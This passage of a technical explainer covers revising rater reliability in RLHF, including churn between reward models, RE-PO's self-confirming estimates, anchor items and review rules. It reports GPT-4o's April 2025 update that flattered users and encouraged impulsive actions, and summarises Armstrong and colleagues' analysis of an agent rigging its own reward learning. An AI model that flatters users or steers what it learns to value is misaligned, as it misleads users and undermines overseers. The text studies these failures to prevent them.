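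They then used gradient ascent to weaken those comparisons' effect on the reward model, and trained the policy further on the prompts it had handled badly. On the other prompts, they penalized any change from the old policy. This took about 3% of the data used to train the original policy.

GPT-4 preferred the new policies' responses to the old ones' on 69–75% of the 500 prompts. On separate test prompts, one small model's win rate against its pre-RLHF version rose from 68.0% to 78.5%. Without the penalty, the new policies won 84–92% of the time on the prompts they had handled badly, but only 32–46% across all 500.

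The main baselines were the old policies, not models retrained without the suspect comparisons, so the results don't measure how closely unlearning approximates full retraining. Some of the gain may come from the extra training on difficult prompts. The method selected comparisons for their resemblance to bad responses, but comparisons from a rater who guessed may be scattered across every topic.

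### Why stored comparisons age

A comparison can become less useful even if the rater was right. As training changes the policy, its responses stop resembling the ones that raters judged, and the reward model becomes less accurate on the new responses. A book chapter published by Manning therefore calls for preference data based on outputs from the model being trained.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to get more out of old comparisons by giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's responses:

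weight = [π(preferred) × π(rejected)] / [π₀(preferred) × π₀(rejected)]

Here π is the current policy's probability of writing a response, and π₀ is the probability under the model that originally wrote it. If the current policy is half as likely as the original model to write the preferred response and a fifth as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Small differences in per-token probabilities multiply over a long response, so the weights can be extremely large or small. The researchers reduced this spread mainly by raising the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of e^−100 into 0.90.

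Their method trains the policy for a while, retrains the reward model with the new weights, and repeats, without needing new labels. On a summarization task, three rounds raised the win rate against reference summaries, averaged over three runs, from 62.9% to 73.6%. A larger reward model replaced human raters in both training and testing. With GPT-4.1 nano in both roles instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

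However, most of the gain may come from a change in the drift penalty rather than from the weights. After each round, the method starts measuring drift from the latest version of the policy instead of from the original model. In a single-run comparison, this change alone, with the original reward model, raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method raised it to 71.7%.

The method takes little extra time. Each reweighted reward model took 52 minutes, and the whole process took 653 minutes instead of 549. But the developer must be able to compute the probability that the original model assigned to each response, so the provenance record should identify that model.

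These weights measure relevance, not reliability. A developer could multiply them by weights based on rater reliability, although Ackermann and colleagues didn't test this. It is less urgent to correct errors in comparisons that no longer resemble the policy's responses. If no old comparison resembles what the policy writes now, reweighting can't replace collecting new judgments.

### When to retrain

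Because a run and its tests cost about the same for a small revision as for a large one, it usually makes sense to collect several revisions first. The developer should retrain when the expected gain from the accumulated changes exceeds the cost of the run and its tests. For relabeled pairs, a simple version is:

net labels corrected × value of each correction > cost of training + cost of tests

New raters make mistakes too, so the gain depends on the net number of corrections, which is about 1,700 for the guesser's 5,000 pairs. If each net correction is worth $10 until the next planned run, the gain is $17,000, too little to justify spending $59,000. After four such cases, the total gain is $68,000 and retraining is worthwhile. The calculation excludes the price of the new judgments once the developer has paid it.

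The value of a correction is the hardest number to estimate. The developer can start by retraining only the reward model and testing it on trusted comparisons, which costs about 1% as much as the full revision. If the reward model barely improves, retraining the policy can probably wait. A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy, though.

Developers can further reduce the compute needed to update a reward model by freezing the underlying language model and training only small networks on top of it. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) did this in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, updating the reward model after every batch of new labels. They used it to choose which responses to compare next, and matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labeled data. Their labels came from an AI judge, and they needed less data because they chose better pairs, so the study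 doesn't establish how often to retrain after revising estimates of rater reliability.

If the developer already plans to train a new policy next month, it can include the revision then at almost no extra cost. Some errors shouldn't wait, though, because the value of correcting them depends on the harm they might cause. A few dozen wrong labels about drug doses could justify an immediate training run.

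## How revisions destabilize what a model has learned to value

Suppose a developer corrects 5,000 labels from a rater who was guessing, then retrains the reward model. The new version picks the better response in 91% of test comparisons, up from 90%, but the two versions may disagree on many more than 1% of those comparisons.

Churn is the share of cases on which two successive versions of a model give different answers. Two models with accuracies of 90% and 91% may differ on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*). The table shows how this works for 1,000 comparisons.

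| How the two models' errors overlap | Old right, new wrong | Old wrong, new right | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model only fixes old errors | 0 | 10 | 1% |
| The errors are independent | 81 | 91 | 17.2% |
| The models never make the same error | 90 | 100 | 19% |

Accuracy hides churn because gains and losses cancel. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) focuses on the losses, called negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. These do the most damage to trust because people have learned where they can rely on the model. When there are only two possible answers, the negative flip rate is half the difference between churn and the accuracy gain. In the last row, that is (19 − 1)/2, or 9% of cases.

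Some flips also matter more than others. A reversal matters little if the reward model had scored two requests for details about a running routine almost equally. But if the model switches from preferring a safe drug dose to preferring a dangerous one, the next policy will learn to prefer the dangerous dose.

### How much a reward model changes without a revision

Retraining on the same labels also produces churn. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) points out that training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, and that even the hardware can affect the result. A developer who compares one model trained before a revision with one trained after it will therefore blame or credit the revision for changes that would have happened anyway.

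*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) measured this variation with ten versions of a reward model. The researchers first trained Google's small language model Gemma-2B-it as a reward model on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the language model, added nine more reward heads (final layers that turn its output into a score) and trained all ten heads on the same comparisons. For each preferred response in four sets of test comparisons, they calculated the variance of the ten scores. The median variance was above 3.8 in every set, a standard deviation of about two points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred.

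Adding two points to every score from one head wouldn't change how it ranks responses, so the researchers also checked the score differences between preferred and rejected responses. These varied substantially too. But that variation doesn't show how often the heads ranked responses differently, because a head that doubles every difference adds variance without reversing any ranking.

The ten heads shared one language model, so ten full retrainings might have varied more. But this stage of training covered only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may be left over from the new heads' starting values.

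Melikidze and colleagues checked their ActiveUltraFeedback results by retraining a reward model on a public preference dataset with five different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. They then ran one seed, 42, five times. Each run adjusted a small set of added parameters on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the gain over that starting model on the benchmark RewardBench 2, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

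| Part of the benchmark | Five different seeds | Seed 42, five times |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 29.8 (1.1) | 29.2 (0.4) |
| Safety | 45.3 (3.6) | 54.6 (0.6) |
| Focus | 49.5 (2.9) | 44.4 (0.6) |
| Ties | 25.3 (7.2) | 25.2 (0.8) |

The overall scores are almost the same, but seed 42 scores 9.3 points higher on safety than the five-seed average and 5.1 points lower on focus. A developer who happened to use seed 42 after a revision could easily conclude that the new labels had made the reward model much safer. Repeating the run with the same seed would seem to confirm this, because the result hardly varies.

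Policies trained with DPO were steadier. The standard deviation of their average score on four benchmarks was 0.3 points across five seeds and 0.4 across repeated runs of one seed. It was higher for two related methods, IPO (1.1 points) and SimPO (1.5). Variation in benchmark averages doesn't measure how many individual answers changed.

Other studies have found that models with similar overall scores can differ on parts of a test. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical events, two models trained on the same preferences with different seeds scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall. They scored 35.0% and 41.5% on questions with four events, but tied at 14.5% on those with six.

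*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) applies the same check to political views. The researchers trained three language models along five paths, using three seeds and the same examples each time, and measured how much the models' agreement with Democratic positions varied. They suggest that GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, adds randomness of its own because different seeds lead the model to write different answers during training and so receive different rewards.

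### Separating the revision from the noise

To isolate a revision's effect, a developer can train several reward models on the old labels and several on the new ones, all with different seeds. Consider one test pair. Suppose a share *a* of the old-label models prefers the first response, and a share *b* of the new-label models does. The chance that two models disagree is then:

two old-label models: 2a(1 − a)

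two new-label models: 2b(1 − b)

one of each: a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (a − b)². The average of this value over all test pairs is the churn the revision added. It is zero only if the revision left the models' preferences unchanged on every pair.

For example, if models trained on the same labels differ on 8% of pairs and models trained on different versions of the labels differ on 11%, the revision added three percentage points. It may have reversed 3% of the pairs, or moved 12% of them halfway to reversal, since 0.12 × 0.5² is also 0.03. A developer who trained only one model on each version would see the two models differ on about 11% of pairs and could attribute all of that difference to the new labels.

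At the earlier estimate of $670 per reward model, training five models on each version of the labels would cost about $6,700. The models trained on the old labels can also help predict where changes will occur. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the cases on which nearly equally good models disagree often include most of those that flip after an update. Before revising any labels, a developer can list the pairs on which the old-label models disagree and have people check the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

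### When a model scores the raters who train it

A revision based on a wrong estimate of rater reliability can also make that estimate look correct. This risk arises when a model helps score the raters whose judgments train it, as in RE-PO, which scores raters partly by how well their choices match the model's predictions.

Suppose a rater is always right, but their estimated reliability starts at 0.9. The model agrees with the rater on 60% of pairs and disagrees on the other 40%, always with 90% confidence. It therefore gives the rater's label a probability of 0.9 when they agree and 0.1 when they disagree.

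RE-PO gives each disputed pair a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5 and each agreed pair a weight of 0.81/0.82, or 0.99. With 60% of pairs agreed and 40% disputed, the average weight is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.79. This average becomes the new reliability estimate, so the next round starts from 0.79 instead of 0.9.

| Estimated reliability | Weight of an agreed label | Weight of a disputed label |
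|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 0.625 (final) | 0.94 | 0.16 |

The estimate settles at 0.625 because it is based on the model's 90% confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time agrees with a rater of reliability η on 0.9η + 0.1(1 − η) of pairs, which equals the observed 60% when η is 0.625. But the model is right only 60% of the time. If its confidence were also 60%, the equation would be 0.6η + 0.4(1 − η) = 0.6, and the estimate would rise to 1, the rater's true reliability.

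The model's overconfidence therefore makes the rater look less reliable than they are. Changing the initial reliability estimate doesn't help if the model's predictions stay the same, because every starting value strictly between 0 and 1 leads to 0.625.

The low reliability estimate also makes it harder for the rater to correct the model. On a disputed pair, ordinary training would produce a correction of 0.9, while RE-PO's is 0.4 at first and about 0.06 once the estimate settles. In real training, the model's confidence would change, so those small corrections might still eventually reverse its preference. But if the developer stores the final weights and trains a new model on them, that model will learn that each disputed label is 84% likely to be wrong. It will then disagree with the rater on the same pairs, which looks like independent evidence against the rater.

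The proof that RE-PO recovers a rater's true reliability assumes that the model's confidence is justified, which it isn't here. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels and make the method fail. They didn't see this in their experiments, which mostly started from capable models already trained to follow instructions. The reliability estimates stayed stable across the settings they tried and correctly tracked two simulated raters when only one became noisier.

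This is good evidence that RE-PO can detect added noise. It is weaker evidence about the case above, where the rater's labels are sound and the model is confidently wrong about one kind of question. The votes and the model's predictions look the same whether the rater or the model is wrong, so the developer needs independent evidence of which labels are correct.

### Steering a model by choosing whom to trust

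Anyone who sets the reliability estimates can also change what the model learns without altering any stored judgments. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 pairs that test whether a model should help with borderline requests. They disagree on 300 pairs, where the first rater prefers the helpful response and the second prefers the refusal. Their 70% agreement is consistent with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.75, whichever rater has the higher number. If the disputed labels follow the rater with the higher estimate, swapping the two numbers changes all 300 from helping to refusing. An audit of the raw votes would not detect this, because the votes stay the same.

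A team that tries several reasonable ways of scoring raters and keeps the model it likes best is also choosing labels based on the model they produce, even if it doesn't intend to. This choice can have a large effect. In the PluriHarms experiment, filtering raters reportedly flipped 18.6% of the verdicts.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a version of this problem in which the agent itself can influence what it learns to value. The agent learns its reward function while already acting to maximize it, so it may push the learning process toward a reward that is easy to earn. The paper defines two properties that a safer learning process should have.

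The first is unriggability, which means that the agent can't steer the process toward a more convenient reward function. One way to write this is that for every reward function R:

expected value of P(R | what the agent has observed) is the same for every policy

The second is uninfluenceability, which means that learning the reward function consists of learning facts about the environment. If μ stands for a possible environment, this can be written as:

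P(R | observations) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | observations)

The agent's actions may affect how much it learns about μ, but not which reward function goes with each μ. This also makes the process unriggable. Before an agent with sound beliefs gathers any evidence, the average of its possible later beliefs about μ equals its current belief, whatever it plans to do, so the average of its later beliefs about R can't depend on its plan either.

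Suppose an agent will learn what counts as a good answer from one of two raters. Rater A gives a long answer 10 points and a short one none. Rater B gives a short answer 6 points and a long one none. The agent learns from B by default, but it can give up one point to learn from A instead. If it learns from B, it writes short answers and gets 6 points. If it switches to A, it writes long answers and gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it switches. The agent can rig the process because its choice of policy changes the probability of learning A's standard from 0 to 1.

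The result is also wasteful, because writing the same long answer without paying would score one point higher by both A's and B's standards. Armstrong and colleagues warn of such decisions, which are worse under every relevant reward function. They also warn that an agent may refuse to learn, or take steps to "learn" facts it already knows.

Suppose instead that a coin toss determines which rater's standard applies, but the agent chooses beforehand whether heads means A or B. Each standard still has a 50% chance of applying, so the agent can't rig the process. It can still influence the process, because its choice determines whose standard applies for any given toss, and there was no fact about the right standard for it to discover.

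In ordinary RLHF, the policy doesn't choose its raters. RE-PO comes closer to the agent in the example, because the policy's probabilities help determine how much weight each rater gets. The algorithm looks for policies and reliabilities that make the stored votes likely, and it can do this by changing the policy or by lowering its estimate of a rater's reliability. Scoring raters on test items with known answers is closer to uninfluenceability, provided someone fixed the answers and the scoring rule before seeing which model they would produce.

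### The April 2025 sycophancy update

Changing the relative weight of feedback sources can alter a model's behavior even if each source looks useful. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

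OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

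Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response 1.0 point above a flattering one, and the user signal scores the flattering response 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest response leads by 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 points. With equal weights, the flattering response leads by 0.25 points. The preference reverses when the primary signal's weight falls below 60%.

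Training the policy can turn such a lead into a large change in behavior. In the formula behind DPO, a response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β). If β is 0.1 and the two responses started out equally likely, a lead of 0.5 makes the honest one about 148 times as likely as the flattering one. After the change in weights, the flattering response is about 12 times as likely as the honest one. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies when a reliability revision changes the scores.

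This case differs from a revision of individual raters because OpenAI added a new group of people who were answering a different question. It didn't discover that some of its raters had been careless, and its account doesn't mention any change to stored judgments. A better estimate of a user's reliability wouldn't have helped, because a thumbs-up may be an accurate record that the user liked a response. The mistake was in how much that approval counted toward the overall goal. But revising individual raters can have a similar effect if those who gain weight share a taste, such as a liking for agreeable answers.

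OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and several things changed at once, so the case doesn't establish how much the user ratings contributed. Evidence from a very different task suggests that the choice of signals can matter more than small changes in their weights. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used various reward formulas to pick a preferred and a rejected text from eight candidates. Two formulas with similar weights picked the same pair for 97.8% of the inputs where both could form a pair, compared with 14.2% for two formulas based on different signals. These figures compare the training data, and the models trained on that data might differ more or less.

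OpenAI's standard tests didn't catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which the company later called the wrong decision. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but hadn't made it part of the tests a model had to pass. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

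### Distillation from the old model

If a developer wants the new model to stay close to the old one, it can include the old model's predictions in the training targets. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Jiang and colleagues use the target:

target = λ × new label + (1 − λ) × old model's probability

With λ = 1, the old model has no influence on the new one, and with λ = 0, the new model is trained only to match the old one. The formula follows from adding a penalty for churn. The penalty uses the divergence between the two models' probabilities, because an answer either flips or doesn't, which makes counting flips awkward during training. With the usual logarithmic loss, a divergence penalty of strength μ has the same effect as training on the target above with λ = 1/(1 + μ). In tests on many datasets and several types of network, this simple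 method performed strongly against other methods for reducing churn.

A drawback is that the new model also learns to repeat the old one's mistakes. Suppose a corrected label favors the first response, to which the old model gives a 10% probability. With λ = 0.5, the target is 0.55, which narrowly reverses the old preference, but with λ = 0.4 it is 0.46, so the new model is still trained to prefer the wrong response. Adam and colleagues describe the same tradeoff between stability and learning from new data.

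A developer could imitate the old model only on pairs whose labels the revision left alone, and use only the new label on the others. An earlier method, anchor loss, also imitates the old model only on some examples, those where it agrees with the label. Jiang and colleagues found that this worked considerably worse than plain distillation. One reason is that it ignores the old model's confidence, so it treats a near tie like a firm mistake. The developer might avoid this problem by departing from the old model only on labels there is a specific reason to correct. However, both studies cover models updated with more data of the same kind, so their results may not apply to labels that the developer now believes are wrong.

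Adam and colleagues propose keeping both models and using the new one's answer only when the new one is more confident. The final answer always comes from one of the two, so the combination can't add negative flips beyond those of the new model. They prove that the combination is at least as accurate as the new model if both models' confidence is justified. But an old model that learned from bad labels may be confidently wrong, as in the RE-PO example. The developer also has to run two models.

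Reinforcement learning needs one consistent score per response, and choosing between the old and new reward models separately for each pair may not provide one. The old model might rank A above B, the new one B above C, and the old one C above A, leaving no consistent ranking.

### Averaging several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the random part of churn without tying the new version's scores to the old version's. Full ensembles take a lot of compute, because the developer must train and run every member of both the old and the new version. Putting several heads on one language model takes much less. Banerjee and colleagues took 51 hours to train their first reward model and only seven more to train the ten heads.

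They also restrained the policy by multiplying the penalty for drift by the variance of the ten heads' scores. They trained 80 small policies with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one, and scored them with a larger reward model. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of the policies did worse than the model they started from, compared with 5% with the new one. The average scores were about the same. With the new penalty, however, the policy changes least where the heads disagree most, which may include the questions the revision was supposed to correct. Heads trained on the same bad labels may also give similar wrong scores.

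### Limits on how much a revision can change

A developer could cap how much each rater's weight changes per revision. If a rater with an estimated reliability of 0.84 turns out to be guessing, the rater's weight should fall from 1.66 to zero. With a cap of 0.5, it would fall to 1.16, 0.66 and 0.16 before reaching zero at the fourth revision. If the developer revises its labels and trains a new model every month, it would train three more models on votes it already knows are uninformative.

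A limit also doesn't correct a bad estimate. In the self-confirming case, limiting each change in estimated reliability to 0.05 would only delay the fall from 0.9 to 0.625 until the sixth revision. The delay helps only if someone uses the time to check the rater. Slower changes aren't always better for training either. When Cao and colleagues varied how far RE-PO moves its reliability estimates after each batch, the win rate was 35.5% when the estimates moved a tenth of the way to their new values, 30.9% when they moved a thousandth of the way, and 31.1% when they moved all the way.

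A limit on churn works better as a trigger for human review than as a ban. For example, the developer might require someone to inspect the flipped pairs whenever a revision raises churn more than two points above the variation between seeds. The developer should also compare each new model with a fixed older version, because ten revisions that each stay just under the limit can add up to a large change. The strictest limit is a lock like the one in Community Notes, which allows no further change.

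### Anchor items

Anchor items are a fixed set of comparisons that trusted people judge without seeing any model's answer. They provide the outside evidence that the self-confirming case lacks. The rater in that example would get every anchor item right. Someone with a reliability of 0.625 would get ten out of ten less than 1% of the time (0.625¹⁰ = 0.009), so a perfect score on even ten anchor items would cast serious doubt on RE-PO's estimate.

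The anchor judgments have to be independent of the model, because people who see an AI model's suggestions often adopt them, as in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. If the people answering the anchor items had followed the model, the rater who was always right would score about 60%, and the anchors would seem to confirm the mistaken estimate. The items should also be a random sample of the pairs the raters judge, because a set of easy questions might leave out the kind on which the model and the rater disagree.

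If the developer never trains on the anchors, it can also use them to check whether successive reward models are drifting. With 200 items, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time is uncertain by about three points in either direction. At $16 per judgment, roughly the price of expert legal work in *JudgmentBench*, having three experts judge each item would cost $9,600. The developer has to replace some items over time as the policy's responses change and raters start to recognize old questions. It should keep the others to compare new models with old ones.

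On questions of value, anchors shift the power to steer the model to the people who judge the anchor items. If those people all favor refusing borderline requests, raters who prefer to help will look unreliable. The developer therefore has to decide whose values the anchors represent, and should score raters on such items only if the raters' job is to match those people's judgments.

### Rules set in advance

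A developer can make it harder to steer a model through revisions by writing the rules for a revision before anyone sees its effect on the labels or the model. The rules should specify what evidence justifies a new estimate, how to calculate it, how far back it applies and who must approve it. The person who sets the estimates shouldn't know which labels will flip.

Without such rules, even honest developers can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose a team tries five equally good ways of reweighting its raters, trains one reward model with each and keeps the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score. Given the variation between seeds that Melikidze and colleagues measured, the winner would score about 1.3 points above the average by luck alone. If the team chose by the safety score instead, the gap would be about 4.2 points.

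Rules can also specify what blocks a release. After the sycophancy update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavior problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on checks by experts, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. A developer could apply the same rules to a model trained on revised labels, since a change that looks minor in the database may significantly affect users.

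Rules are slow and cover only the problems their writers anticipated. OpenAI's review process in April 2025 didn't test for the behavior that caused the trouble. A strict schedule could also delay an urgent correction, so the rules should allow emergency changes, provided that the reason is recorded before anyone retrains the model and an independent reviewer checks the change afterward.
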